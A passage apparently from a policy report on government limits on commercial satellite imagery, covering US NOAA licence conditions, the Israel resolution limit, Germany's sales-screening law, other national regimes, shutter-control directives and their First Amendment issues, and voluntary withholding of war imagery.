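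One company official called the conditions "a big step backwards". Another pointed out that they set no deadline for NOAA to respond to a notice, so an operator might miss its chance to take a picture while waiting for a reply. A third, less hostile industry source said that a company with such a fleet might have waited more than a year under the old system to learn what it could do, and now it could plan. But the source expected the United States to end up second in rapid imaging, because foreign companies moved faster than officials could adjust the limits.

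Government officials answered that the conditions did not restrict images of the rest of the world. A list of places does burden a company far less than a worldwide limit on its cameras. But when the list is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether every place on it needs protection.

### The removals of 2023

The first temporary conditions reached their three-year limit on 19 July 2023. Commerce removed 39 of them from existing licences and announced the change that August in the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses*. It lifted every temporary condition then in force on X-band radar, the frequency range that the sharpest commercial radars use. It also removed some conditions on rapid repeat imaging and on photographing other satellites. For certain kinds of imaging, it reduced a worldwide restriction to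 less than one percent of the Earth's surface.

Umbra published images at 16-centimetre resolution the same day. Its satellites could already take them, so the company could offer a better product without launching new satellites.

A few conditions stayed at the request of the Secretary of Defense, who must confirm each year that they are still needed. The office did not list them, so nobody outside the government can judge whether they deserved their extension. A Commerce official told Breaking Defense that the expiries showed "a healthy process" in which security officials adapt to foreign competition. Most of the limits did expire on schedule, and the older licences had no mechanism for that. In its policy page *Remote Sensing*, the Satellite Industry Association still calls for regular reviews of the restrictions.

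### Israel and the market

Congress wrote the limit on images of Israel into law in 1996. Under the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, an American licensee's images of Israel may be "no more detailed or precise" than those already on sale commercially. The amendment also covers Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories such as Gaza. No other country has this protection. In NPR's *The U.S. has special rules for satellites over one country* (2023), Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists says the amendment "doesn't even apply to the U.S."

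The amendment doesn't specify a resolution limit. Commerce set the limit at two metres in 1998 and kept it there for 22 years, for both cameras and radar. Under the current rule, each licence forbids images of Israel finer than the figure Commerce most recently published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. A new figure applies to every licensee at once, without licence amendments or a vote in Congress. The limit covers both new and archived images. It also covers products that licensees make from their images, which the rest of the licensing rule mostly doesn't regulate.

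A limit tied to the market can update automatically, but officials still have to check the market and decide what counts as available. Congress wrote only that the images must be available from commercial sources. The Commerce Department reads this to mean "readily and consistently available in sufficient quantities" from sellers outside the United States, which is harder to satisfy.

Commerce reviewed the limit in October 2018 and left it at two metres. NOAA's *Notice of Findings Regarding Non-U.S. Commercial Availability of Satellite Imagery* (2018) acknowledged that foreign companies were taking finer pictures of Israel. But it found that very little of this imagery was for sale, that customers had to apply for it, and that the terms of sale often stopped them from passing it on.

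Twenty months later Commerce reached the opposite conclusion. Brothers's study found 12 commercial operators in eight foreign countries with satellites that could take images finer than two metres. Her office asked 16 operators and resellers about images of Israel. Five sold images finer than two metres, seven did not, and four gave no clear answer. The sharpest of the 12 samples had a GSD of 0.4 metres. In July the Department of Commerce's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020) made 0.4 metres the new limit, which increased the number of pixels covering a car from two to 51.

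The market is unlikely to have moved that far in 20 months, though some sellers may have relaxed their terms. The old figure had probably been out of date for years. Al-Shabaka's *The US Law Restricting Satellite Imagery of Palestine-Israel*, from a Palestinian policy network that opposed the law, argued before the change that foreign companies already offered images of the area at 0.4 to 0.7 metres. The limit also did not cover American resellers, who need no licence. A shop in Virginia could legally sell a foreign company's sharp picture of Tel Aviv, while an American satellite operator could not sell its own.

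Fradley (2020), in *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant*, described a campaign that he and a colleague, Andrea Zerbini, ran against the two-metre limit because it directly hindered their archaeological project. Israeli officials were unhappy with the looser limit. Amnon Harari, the head of Israel's space programmes, said, "It's always preferable to be seen blurred, rather than precisely".

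The limit for images of Israel was still 0.4 metres when war broke out in Gaza in October 2023. NOAA's list that summer showed French and Chinese satellites with images at 0.30 metres, but it covered sales in general, and a company that sells such images of other places might not sell them of Israel. American companies have to wait for a foreign competitor to release a sharper image of Israel before they can ask NOAA for a new limit. Joe Morrison, an Umbra executive, explained in Payload's *Limits on Collecting Satellite Imagery Over Israel Continue* that if a foreign company published one at 0.30 metres, American companies could take it to NOAA to make that request.

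Licensees also restrict their images more than the law requires. Morrison said that if a corner of a picture of Gaza, Lebanon or Egypt includes Israel, Umbra applies the limit to the whole scene. He saw "absolutely no upside" in testing the limit. Applying it too widely loses only some detail and avoids risking the company's licence over a misjudged boundary.

### Delay, lost sales and foreign rivals

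The limits delayed sales. GeoEye-1 began commercial service in February 2009, and without the half-metre limit its owner could have sold 0.41-metre images to everyone straight away. Most customers had to wait until June 2014 for the satellite's full detail. The limit kept about a third of the available pixels from them until the satellite moved to a higher orbit in 2013, and about 15 percent after that.

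It is much harder to show that the delay protected anyone. NOAA's judgement that the early restrictions worked is plausible for the years when American companies were often the only source of such images, but the agency gave no example of an attack or a discovery that a limit had prevented. Any examples may well be secret.

The record on Israel is better evidence that a limit can keep detail away from ordinary buyers. As late as 2018 they had trouble buying detailed images of the country, and in 2020 more of the sellers that Brothers's office contacted refused than agreed. Some of this was the choice of foreign companies and governments rather than the effect of American law. But a determined enemy needed only one willing seller, or a friendly government with its own satellites. Brothers counted 13 foreign states with dual-use satellites that had a resolution finer than two metres. Jeffrey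 Lewis, who studies satellite images at the Middlebury Institute, told NPR in 2023 that "you can almost always get a picture of any place".

NOAA's suggestion that the limits encouraged foreign competition is strongest for radar, because customers other than the US government had to buy images finer than half a metre abroad. This is good evidence that American companies lost sales, but weak evidence that the foreign companies existed because of the limits.

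The history of optical imaging suggests that foreign rivals would have emerged whether or not Washington restricted American companies. Commerce relaxed the optical limit while its licensee was still ahead, and French and Chinese companies still went on to offer 0.30-metre images. By mid-2023 NOAA judged that sellers outside its licensing system could match 74 of the 97 systems it had licensed. This is weak evidence, because the comparison covers only two technologies, optical and radar, and governments pay for much of the industry. The limits could still have changed how much of the market American companies held when those rivals arrived. A customer who signed with a foreign radar company while American companies were limited to half-metre images may still be helping to fund that company's next satellite.

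## Screening each sale: Germany's law and other national systems

A limit on resolution withholds detail from every buyer, whether a mapmaker or an enemy. Germany lets its companies sell sharper images but makes them check every request before supplying the data, a method known as sales screening. The seller considers how detailed the data is, what place it shows, how old it is and who is asking. If this check raises a concern, the seller needs a permit from a federal office for that sale.

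### A law to go with a radar satellite

In 2007 Germany launched TerraSAR-X, a satellite whose sharp radar images were meant for civilian customers. German export law controlled satellites and their parts but not the pictures they took. Officials worried about images of places where German soldiers were serving or large numbers of refugees were moving. Industry also needed a law, because nearly all capable satellites contained some American parts that required US export approval, and the US government expected the buyer's country to have security rules for selling the data. According to slides from DLR (2007), the German space agency, officials consulted the United States and Canada as partners on the draft law.

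The result was the Bundestag's *Satellitendatensicherheitsgesetz* (2007), or Satellite Data Security Act, which took effect that December. The economics ministry (Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Technologie) set out the working details in its *Verordnung zum Satellitendatensicherheitsgesetz* (2008), an ordinance last amended in October 2023.

### One licence to fly, another to sell

American law requires a licence for every private imaging satellite, whatever its resolution, while the German Act applies only to "high-grade" systems. For an ordinary camera, that means a resolution of 2.5 metres or finer in at least one direction. The threshold is 3 metres for radar, 5 metres for thermal infrared, and 10 metres for sensors that record more than 49 bands of light. The Act covers German citizens and companies, foreign companies with their head office in Germany, and anyone who commands a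 satellite from German soil. It does not apply to a system that another EU country has approved under a comparable law.

Whoever controls the satellite needs an operator licence from the Federal Office of Economics and Export Control (BAFA). BAFA must grant it if the operator is reliable, produces the satellite's commands in Germany and keeps intruders away from its equipment. The operator must also protect its commands and data with methods that the federal information security office (BSI) has declared suitable. Employees with access to the control or data systems undergo a security check.

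The operator must log every command and keep the record for at least five years, whereas the standard American conditions no longer require a log of what a satellite photographed. BAFA can also change a licence if the facts or the law change, a power that the US Commerce Department gave up in 2020. Foreign buyers must report any purchase that gives them 25 percent or more of an operator's votes, and the economics ministry then has a month to block the deal.

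Selling the data requires a second licence, with similar conditions on reliability and security. The seller must check each customer's identity and ask for the names and usual places of residence of everyone meant to handle the data. The Act defines "data" to include any product made from the satellite's signals, however heavily processed, so it covers more than the raw and basic images that American rules regulate.

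### The seller's questions

The seller applies the test, but the ministry decides what counts as sensitive. Under the Act, the ordinance may not leave the seller "any scope for own discretion". It reduces the check to questions with yes-or-no answers, which amount to this:

1. Is the customer a German military or intelligence agency, or the federal government using its emergency right to priority? If so, the sale needs no permit.
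2. Will the data go to a ground station in one of 22 listed countries, which include Russia, China and Iran? If so, it needs a permit, unless the station belongs to NATO, the EU, one of their members, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland.
3. Does the data come from a thermal infrared sensor or one with a very large number of bands? If so, it needs a permit.
4. Is the image coarser than 2.5 metres, or does it show only the polar regions? If so, it needs no permit.
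5. Does it show one of 26 listed areas, such as Ukraine, Syria, Mali, Kosovo, or Israel and the Palestinian territories? If so, it needs a permit, however old it is.
6. Will an ordinary customer get the image less than five days after the satellite took it? If so, it needs a permit when its resolution is 1.2 metres or finer, or when it is a radar image that includes phase information, which analysts can use to measure small movements of the ground.

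The last question does not apply to security agencies of the NATO and EU countries and the four other partners, or to contractors those agencies have authorised.

Suppose an insurance company wants a half-metre-resolution image of a flooded town in Portugal. The satellite takes it on a Monday and the seller delivers it a week later. The sale needs no permit because the image comes from an ordinary camera, Portugal is on neither list, and more than five days have passed. If the insurer wants the image delivered on Tuesday, a day after it was taken, the seller must refer the request to BAFA.

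If a newspaper asks for a year-old picture of Odesa at two-metre resolution, the seller must refer the request because Ukraine is a listed area. A French general asking for it would also need a permit, since only German agencies are exempt from the area list. If the resolution were three metres, any existing customer of the seller could have the picture immediately.

### Permits and waiting

BAFA must grant the permit if the sale would not endanger Germany's vital security interests, disturb the peaceful coexistence of nations or seriously harm German foreign relations. The Act requires a decision within a month. But the insurer in the example can get its picture without a permit by waiting five days. For ordinary customers who want sharp pictures of unlisted places, the rule probably works mostly as a short delay. The newspaper can't avoid the permit by waiting, because its picture of Odesa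 will need one however old it is.

BAFA may issue a collective permit that covers repeated requests of the same kind from one customer, normally for up to three years. It can also let a company show the public previews with greatly reduced detail.

A company that wants to publish high-grade data without a request needs a permit, even if the data would pass every check described above. In the United States, Umbra released its sharpest radar images on the day its limits expired, but under German law it would have had to apply for a permit first.

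The Act doesn't require BAFA to publish how many sales are referred to it or refused, and no figures seem to be public. The figures would be easy to compile, because sellers must record every request, the result of the check and the delivery, and keep these records for at least five years. Without published figures, nobody outside the government can tell whether BAFA stops many sales or approves nearly all of them.

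In November 2026, Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Nutzung von Satellitenbildern* (2026), an interview with the satellite researcher Michael Anthony about why transparency matters, named Germany among the states that limit access to images of crisis regions. The month before, journalists had noticed that free images of Gaza and parts of the West Bank from the European Union's Sentinel satellites appeared to be arriving 24 hours late (Williams, 2026, *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*). Germany did not cause this delay, and Sentinel's images are too coarse to meet the German thresholds, but the method resembles the five-day rule because the public still gets the images later.

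### Fixed targets and front companies

A five-day delay makes an image much less useful for finding a column of tanks, but hardly less useful for locating an airfield. Thompson's scenario of an Iranian missile attack on an American base in Qatar involves a fixed target, and Qatar is not on Germany's area list. A week-old half-metre image of the base would pass the check unless the data went to a ground station in a listed country, though sanctions or another law might still prevent the sale. A permanent resolution limit would at least have blurred the buildings.

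The area list can protect fixed targets only in places that officials have thought to include. Iran is not on it, so during the 2026 war a German seller could have supplied an ordinary customer with a sharp image of an Iranian site, without a permit, after five days. The economics ministry can add a country by ordinance, with the agreement of the foreign, defence and interior ministries.

Resale is harder to control. The Act governs the handling of data only up to dissemination, and DLR's slides show the data passing from the customer to a "downstream customer". The seller asks who is meant to see the image, but under the ordinance it checks only the customer against the list of trusted recipients. A front company in a friendly country could name its own staff, wait five days and forward the file.

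Even where the ordinance deals with intermediaries, it relies on their word. A contractor working for an allied security agency must promise to pass the data only to that agency, and the seller can accept the promise unless it has concrete evidence of a breach. The Act leaves the seller little room for judgement, so effective screening depends mainly on how much the seller can find out about a customer who lies.

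A careless or incomplete check can bring a fine of up to €50,000, and the most serious administrative offences can bring fines of up to €500,000. Deliberately breaking the screening rules is a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, if it could substantially endanger German security or foreign relations.

### Pressure to loosen the rules

The ordinance's resolution thresholds date from 2008. The German aerospace industry association asked for changes to the delivery times and sensitivity criteria, and for lower fees or none (BDLI, 2023). It was still asking for a revision in April 2026, when it updated its entry in parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *Satellitendatensicherheitsgesetz*, 2024). Baumann, Mey and colleagues (2023), in a legal study of the commercial space industry, also concluded that the Act needed to catch up with technology and the market.

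The most detailed proposal comes from Planet Labs, an American company that operates a large fleet of imaging satellites, has its European headquarters in Berlin and planned to open a satellite factory there in autumn 2026. In *Satelliten-Lizenzierung in Deutschland* (2026), which it sent to the parliamentary groups in July, the company said it might want to license satellites in Europe but called the German Act a considerable obstacle. It proposed moving the threshold for a high-grade camera from 2.5 metres to 25 centimetres and replacing the check on each request with a government blacklist of dangerous customers.

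Planet argues for a new threshold on the grounds that customers can already buy 30-centimetre images from French, Israeli and Chinese satellites. The German Act requires the ministry to consider whether comparable data is on sale abroad, but as one factor among several, whereas in the United States availability largely determines how strict a licence is. The German threshold of 2.5 metres is old, and at that resolution a car covers little more than one pixel.

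But besides screening, the threshold determines whether an operator needs a licence, security checks on staff and a log of commands. Under Planet's proposal, an operator selling 30-centimetre pictures would need none of these. The ministry could answer the complaint about foreign competition and keep its supervision by retaining the licences and relaxing only the screening, for instance by lowering the 1.2-metre figure in the last question.

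Planet complains that checking every image is a disproportionate burden for a company that delivers terabytes of them a day. A computer can answer most of the questions in a check almost instantly, since they depend on the sensor, resolution, coordinates and date. Identifying the customer takes longer, and so does waiting for BAFA when a customer suddenly wants to monitor a different place. A blacklist would remove the wait for BAFA, and Planet adds that the government could update it quickly and fit it into a common European response to a crisis.

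A blacklist would also be less precise than the German system. It would stop known enemies from buying anything, even harmless pictures of wheat fields, but let everyone else buy fresh images of a battlefield, including an enemy who had set up a new company. The German check can delay a sharp image of troops on the move even if the seller doesn't know that the customer is dangerous.

Reform may come as part of a wider law on space activities, which Germany has discussed for years. The legal guide Chambers' *Space Law 2025* (2025) forecast a draft before the end of that year. The next edition, Chambers' *Space Law 2026* (2026), reported that Germany still had no general space law and that the Satellite Data Security Act and its ordinance continued to apply.

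### Germany's powers in a crisis

BAFA can temporarily ban an operator from sending data to a ground station or licensed seller, and a seller from supplying data. Under the Act, these bans are meant to make a particular company meet its obligations, so they seem closer to enforcement tools than to the American power to interrupt a company that has done nothing wrong. BAFA can also hand a satellite's operation to a special commissioner at the operator's expense. In a sudden crisis, the ministry's ability to rewrite the country lists may be more useful, because a new entry applies to every seller at once.

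Operators and sellers must also put the government's requests ahead of all others if NATO's mutual defence clause takes effect, if Germany is under attack or in a formal state of tension or internal emergency, or if German forces or diplomats working abroad against a security threat are in danger. The company may charge roughly the average market price. The Act rules out any further claim, so the company bears any loss from missing another customer's deadline because of the government's order.

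### Canada, France, Japan and India

Other countries use different mixes of licences, sales rules and emergency powers. The French entry describes the 2008 law as originally passed, and the Indian entry describes a 2011 policy, which India followed with a broader one in 2023.

| Country | Who needs permission | Limit in normal times | Power in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (2007) | Operators and sellers of high-grade data | A check on each request, with permits for sensitive ones | Temporary bans on individual companies; priority for the government |
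| Canada (2005) | Anyone operating an imaging satellite system, including Canadians abroad | Restrictions on distribution under each licence | Ministers can interrupt service or demand priority |
| France (2008) | Operators of detailed imaging systems had to file a declaration, not get a licence | Restrictions that officials chose to impose | The same officials could restrict the activity at any time |
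| Japan (2016) | Operators controlling a detailed imaging satellite from Japan; companies that want to receive detailed data | Detailed data goes only to approved recipients | The prime minister can ban supply of specified data for a set period |
| India (2011) | Satellite operators, and distributors of satellite data within India | Government clearance for images finer than one metre, with easier access for official users | The government reserved the right to control imaging and distribution |

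Japan's law deals most directly with resale. A company needs a certificate before it can receive detailed data, and any company that holds such data can normally pass it only to another approved party. Officials examine each recipient once instead of examining each purchase. This shrinks the market, because a customer who wants one detailed picture must qualify first or accept a less sensitive version.

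French officials had the most freedom to choose a remedy. A company declared its activity and could carry on unless officials intervened to protect defence, foreign policy or international commitments. This spared most companies from applying for a permit but gave them little notice of what might be forbidden. India's 2011 policy was closer to a fixed limit, with routine sales of images coarser than one metre. IN-SPACe, a government body created in 2020, now authorises private space companies in India.

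Canada gives its ministers the broadest explicit emergency powers in this group. The Government of Canada's *Remote Sensing Space Systems Act* (2005) bars anyone from operating an imaging system "directly or indirectly" without a licence. The official summary, reproduced on openparliament.ca, uses the term "special powers" for the powers to interrupt service and demand priority access. The foreign minister can use them to protect Canada's international relations and obligations, and the defence minister can use them to protect the country and its forces. The foreign minister can also cancel a licence on similar grounds after notifying the company, whereas the US government has to persuade a federal judge.

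Canada also commissions outside reviews of the Act. The consultancy Space Strategies Consulting carried out Global Affairs Canada's *2022 independent review of the Remote Sensing Space Systems Act (RSSSA)* (2022). In June 2026, the Government of Canada still listed April 2007 as the date of the Act's last amendment.

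## The order to stop or limit imaging

An act of Parliament lets Canada's ministers interrupt a satellite company's operations. The American government relies instead on the licence, which requires some companies to obey a limited-operations directive.

The procedure for issuing an order to stop or limit imaging is in section IV(D) of NOAA's *Memorandum of Understanding Among the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, and Interior* (2017), which also covers the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. NOAA made the memorandum an appendix to its 2020 licensing rule. Commenters worried that the departments could later rewrite it without public notice, so NOAA tied the rule to the version signed on 25 April 2017. A newer version would have no effect under the rule until Commerce completed a public rulemaking. The 2017 text was still in NOAA's regulations in August 2026.

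### Who decides

Only the Secretary of Defense and the Secretary of State can initiate a directive. The Secretary of Defense can do so "during periods of increased concern for national security", after consulting the Director of National Intelligence and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Secretary of State can do so to meet international obligations or foreign policy interests. Neither may delegate the decision to a deputy, although an acting secretary can make it.

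The rank of the decision-maker matters because the triggers are so loose. "Increased concern" sets no minimum level of danger, and "foreign policy interests" could cover almost anything an ally might ask for. Company sources complained to Satellite Today (2000) that the guidelines gave political appointees no standards for judging whether a threat existed. When NOAA next revised its regulations, a commenter asked for such standards and the agency refused. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Land Remote-Sensing Space Systems* (2006) explained that national security strategy documents dealt with when to interrupt a company's operations, and that the question was outside the scope of the regulations. The regulations therefore describe how an order would reach a company but not what would prompt it.

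If there is time, the departments, the intelligence director's office and the Joint Chiefs first try to agree on what to restrict. They must leave the Secretary of Commerce enough time to discuss any disagreement in person with the secretary who wants the order. That secretary can decide without consulting Commerce if he or she specifically finds that the matter is too urgent.

Commerce cannot refuse once Defense or State has decided. It receives a written determination describing the interest at risk and must notify the companies immediately. A Secretary of Commerce who thinks the restrictions are wrong must still impose them, but can object to the other secretary and the White House at the same time. The president's national security adviser may then call cabinet-level talks or refer the dispute to the president.

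The memorandum sets a target of seven working days, or nine to eleven calendar days, for settling such a dispute. Missing the target has no consequence, and the order stays in force throughout. In a licensing dispute, by contrast, Commerce waits to issue the licence while the departments argue. Enforcing the order before the dispute is settled makes sense in an emergency, because nobody can recall a picture once a customer has it. But a company that turns out to have been right will still have lost more than a week of sales.

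### How the order reaches a company

*Compliance and Monitoring*, an Office of Space Commerce guide for licensees, describes the last steps. The compliance staff collect the technical data they need on the satellites, prepare the directive and send it by phone, email or both. The company must immediately acknowledge receiving the order and put it into effect. If it fails to comply at any point, it must report the failure as soon as possible. When the "appropriate authority" tells the staff that the emergency is over, they send a second notice that cancels the order.

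This process depends on a small licensing office at NOAA, which lost its entire senior staff in mass firings in February 2025. *Firings sap NOAA office responsible for licensing remote sensing satellite firms* (Breaking Defense, 2025) quoted an email telling companies that "no senior personnel remain in the office" and that NOAA's lawyers would temporarily handle correspondence. The lawyers could presumably have forwarded a directive, but it would have been harder to work out which satellites it should cover and what each could do short of shutting down.

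### The smallest area and the shortest period

Under the memorandum, restrictions should cover "the smallest area and for the shortest period necessary" to protect the interest at stake. It also lists several alternatives to a complete ban, which it calls "modified operations". It names them without explaining them, but they would work roughly like this:

| Measure | What the company does | What customers still get |
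|---|---|---|
| Delay | Holds images back for hours or days | The same images, later |
| Coarser data | Reduces the detail before delivery | Current images with less detail |
| Narrower field of view | Leaves part of the area out of the picture | Images of the surroundings |
| Obfuscation | Blurs or masks particular places | The rest of each image |
| Encryption | Scrambles the data | Full data for those with the key, nothing for others |

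The best choice depends on what the armed forces need to hide. Suppose warships will spend six days loading at a port. Delaying the images by a week would conceal the ships' departure and still give an insurer or a port planner usable pictures. The same delay would do little to hide a radar station that will stay in place for a year. Masking the station might help for longer, although a blurred patch shows a careful viewer where to look.

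Encryption can restrict who receives a commercial satellite's data. Under the regulations in force before 2020, the government could limit certain data to itself and recipients it approved (NOAA, 2017). A company under such an order could keep imaging at full capacity for the government while its other customers got nothing. The current wording still allows this, since it includes encryption and any "other means to control the use of the data".

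The memorandum does not require officials to choose these milder measures, and it may not even require them to consider the measures. Under its key sentence, alternatives to a ban "shall be considered as 'modified operations'". This could mean that officials must consider the alternatives, or merely that the alternatives go by that name. The duty to keep restrictions small favours the first reading.

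A directive also doesn't need an end date. Unlike a temporary condition on a new kind of satellite, it lasts until someone cancels it, and neither the rule nor the memorandum requires a review after a set time. The rule does describe the limits as temporary, so an order that lasted years would be hard to reconcile with it, though one that lasted months might not be.

### What a company must have ready

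The rule requires a company to have encryption ready that uses a method approved by the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a key at least 256 bits long.

The rule doesn't require a company to prepare for the other measures in the table, but under the memorandum, officials can use a milder measure only if the company "has provisions to implement" it. A company that can encrypt its data but can't delay or blur images of a single harbour may leave officials with little choice except a ban. It could reduce that risk at little cost by building those functions in advance. Commerce sends the documents explaining how each company would comply to Defense, State, the intelligence director's office and the Joint Chiefs, so the people drafting an order should know what each company can do.

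### Which companies must obey

A directive binds only companies in Tier 2 and Tier 3. Tier 1 covers companies whose images customers can also get from sources outside American licensing. The NOAA rule lists every condition of a Tier 1 licence, and obeying directives is not one of them.

*Blind Spots* (2026), a *Columbia Journalism Review* article about the loss of satellite images during the Iran war, describes shutter control as part of the licence that every American operator needs. That was a fair description before 2020 but no longer is. The article also credits the 2020 changes with the promise to restrict only the smallest area for the shortest period, but that promise was already in the memorandum three years earlier.

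Two years before the rule created this exemption, the Aerospace Corporation (2018), a non-profit that advises the government on space, warned that shutter control would be ineffective if it applied only to American systems. The exemption probably covers most licensed systems. If the tiers follow NOAA's mid-2023 comparison with outside sellers, a directive could apply to only 23 of the 97 systems the agency had licensed. To stop every American company from selling pictures of a war, the government would then need most of them to cooperate voluntarily.

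### No publicly known use

*Blind Spots* reported in May 2026 that the government had never formally invoked the power. The public evidence supports this. In 2002, Rowberg was still writing about what would happen "if and when it is invoked". The government used other means in the two best-known cases of withheld war imagery. It bought the pictures of Afghanistan in 2001, and it asked companies to withhold images voluntarily during the 2026 war. As late as 30 November 2026, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* described companies as holding back images of the Middle East at Washington's request.

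The evidence cannot rule out a secret order. Copies of each determination go to two White House advisers, and the memorandum does not require anyone to tell Congress or the public. The annual licensing report, which might have mentioned an order, lapsed in 2020. A two-day restriction on one harbour, sent to a couple of companies, could have passed unnoticed, but a long or wide one would almost certainly have come to light because paying customers would have asked about missing images. Such an order has probably never been issued, but "no publicly known use" is a safer description than "never used".

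### The First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and of the press, and American courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that block publication in advance. The industry objected on these grounds as soon as NOAA issued its detailed rules in 2000. Robert Merges and Glenn Reynolds had already raised the issue in the 1980s, before any private company had an imaging satellite in orbit, in *News Media Satellites and the First Amendment*, published in volume 3 of the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. Raphael Prober returned to the subject in 2003 with an article whose subtitle contrasts "tomorrow's technology" with "yesterday's regulations".

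The case against directives starts with two Supreme Court decisions. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the court struck down a law that let judges close scandal-mongering newspapers, but it accepted that a government at war could stop the press from printing troopship sailing dates or troop locations. In 1971 the court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. One justice in the majority would have required proof of direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the nation, a far stricter standard than a period of "increased concern".

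The procedure is also vulnerable to legal challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor who wanted to ban a film had to go to court promptly and prove the case there. Under a directive to stop or limit imaging, a cabinet secretary decides, another department passes the order on, and no judge is involved.

The government's best reply is that a directive regulates a licensed satellite operator and leaves the press alone. *Blind Spots* argues that the order is largely protected from a First Amendment challenge because it goes to a corporation rather than a news publisher. The operator's corporate status matters little, since most newspapers belong to corporations too. The stronger point is that a newspaper loses a supplier but remains free to print any picture it already has. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on travel to Cuba and held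 that the right to publish does not include an unlimited right to gather information. In 1972, it accepted that news gathering has some constitutional protection but did not say how much.

This reply works better for some orders than for others. An order not to photograph a place restricts an activity, much as a travel ban does. Blocking the release of a picture the company has already taken is closer to censorship, particularly since the Supreme Court held in 2011, in a case about pharmacy records, that creating and sharing information counts as speech. The measures that hurt a company least may therefore be the hardest to defend in court, because a delay or a blur lets the satellite keep working but restricts images that already exist.

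The government could also argue that the company agreed to the condition when it took the licence. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review before publication. But Snepp learned secrets through his job, whereas an imaging company sees only what its own camera records. Courts are also wary when a government requires people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a licence they need to work legally.

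If a television network operated the satellite itself, most of the government's reply would fail, because the licensed operator and the news publisher would be the same company. Merges and Reynolds called news satellites a case study in how the law treats new technologies, and the precedents on that question are mixed. The Supreme Court has let the government impose duties on broadcasters that the Court would not accept for newspapers, partly because radio frequencies are scarce. Imaging satellites need frequencies to send their pictures down, but one satellite can take pictures without another having to stop.

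No court has settled any of this, chiefly because the government has issued no known order to challenge. Rowberg expected a lawsuit if the government ever used the power, and noted that the 2001 purchase had avoided one. Imaging companies would have the clearest right to sue, but they have good reasons not to, since the government is often their largest customer. News organisations have more to gain from a lawsuit, but they would first have to persuade a judge that they were entitled to sue over an order not addressed to them.

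The outcome would probably depend on the order's terms. A week's ban on pictures of a port where troops were boarding ships would fit the exception in *Near* almost exactly. The government would have much more trouble defending an open-ended ban across several countries, especially if the withheld pictures showed bomb damage that people on the ground could already see. Benjamin Strick, an investigator who works with satellite images, told CJR that independent checking matters most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike. Even if a lawsuit succeeded, the pictures would usually become available only after that period.

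### Appeals and compensation

A company has almost no way to contest a directive inside the government. Directives are not among the decisions that the rule lets a company appeal. A company might argue that a directive amounts to a new licence condition, which it can appeal. But appeals are barred if they involve "the conduct of military or foreign affairs functions", and nearly every appeal against a directive would.

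The memorandum's final section states that it creates no legal rights, so on its own the promise to restrict imaging only over the smallest area and for the shortest period would be unenforceable. The licensing rule may give a company slightly more protection, because it requires companies to obey directives that follow a determination made "pursuant to the procedures in Section IV(D)". If a deputy secretary had signed the determination instead of the secretary, the company could argue in federal court that its licence didn't oblige it to obey. An argument that the area was too large would be much weaker, since the memorandum leaves that judgement to the secretary who wants the order.

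The company would probably also bear the cost of an order. The 1992 Act's reimbursement clause, now in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, covers only "technical modifications" that the government imposes for national security reasons. Commerce may require the department that wanted the change to repay the company's extra costs or unrecoverable development costs, "but not for anticipated profits". The clause doesn't mention temporary orders. A company might use it to recover the price of new equipment, but most of the damage from a directive would be lost sales and customers lost to foreign suppliers.

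The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes, so a company could instead sue for compensation. NOAA's standard licence, which "creates no property right in the Licensee", seems to have been written with such a claim in mind. The company would still own its satellites and contracts, but it would have to convince a court that a temporary order had taken one or the other.

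## Restricting images without an order

In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the US government wanted control of the best commercial pictures of the country. Every American imaging licence then allowed the government to order the seller to stop, but it chose to pay instead. In later wars, officials have mostly relied on contracts and requests. Companies have also practised voluntary withholding, which means limiting their own images without a legal order, either at the government's request or on their own initiative.

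### Buying up Afghanistan

Ikonos was the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in high resolution at the time, and the Pentagon bought all of its available imaging time, according to CJR. The National Imagery and Mapping Agency paid the satellite's owner, Space Imaging, about $1.9 million a month for exclusive rights. The deal kept the pictures from everyone else for about two months and cost less than $4 million in total.

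A contract suited both sides. Space Imaging's industry had yet to make a profit, and an order would have cost the company sales. The government did not need a cabinet secretary to declare a threat, and news organisations had no order to challenge in court. Critics still saw the purchase as censorship and called it "checkbook shutter control". They suspected that officials wanted to hide civilian casualties, since American spy satellites already took sharper pictures. The government said it needed the extra images, including unclassified ones it could share with allies. That is a good reason to buy images, but exclusive rights make sense only to keep them from others, whether the Taliban or the press.

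The method works best when there is one seller. By 2026 the government would have had to pay several American companies and Airbus in France, and Chinese companies would have had little reason to take the money.

### Gaza and Ukraine

When war broke out in Gaza in October 2023, American law already barred licensees from selling images of the territory at resolutions finer than 0.4 metres. Planet Labs and Maxar (now Vantor) went further by limiting or delaying their images of the region, according to CJR, which does not say whether officials had asked them to. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told the magazine that such limits were "business as usual" and that the only difference in 2026 was that the public knew about them.

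Other governments make these arrangements too. In May 2024 Ukraine announced a memorandum with satellite companies, which it did not name, to limit the distribution of images of its territory because Russia could exploit them.

In March 2025 President Trump paused aid and intelligence for Ukraine, and the US government temporarily suspended Ukraine's use of a platform of unclassified commercial images it had bought. The government didn't need to order any company to withhold images, because it was only refusing to share its own purchases. Ukraine could still try to buy images directly, but an army at war can't easily replace a supplier quickly. Vantor and similar companies then saw more interest from governments that wanted their own satellites and data.

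### Planet Labs and the Iran war

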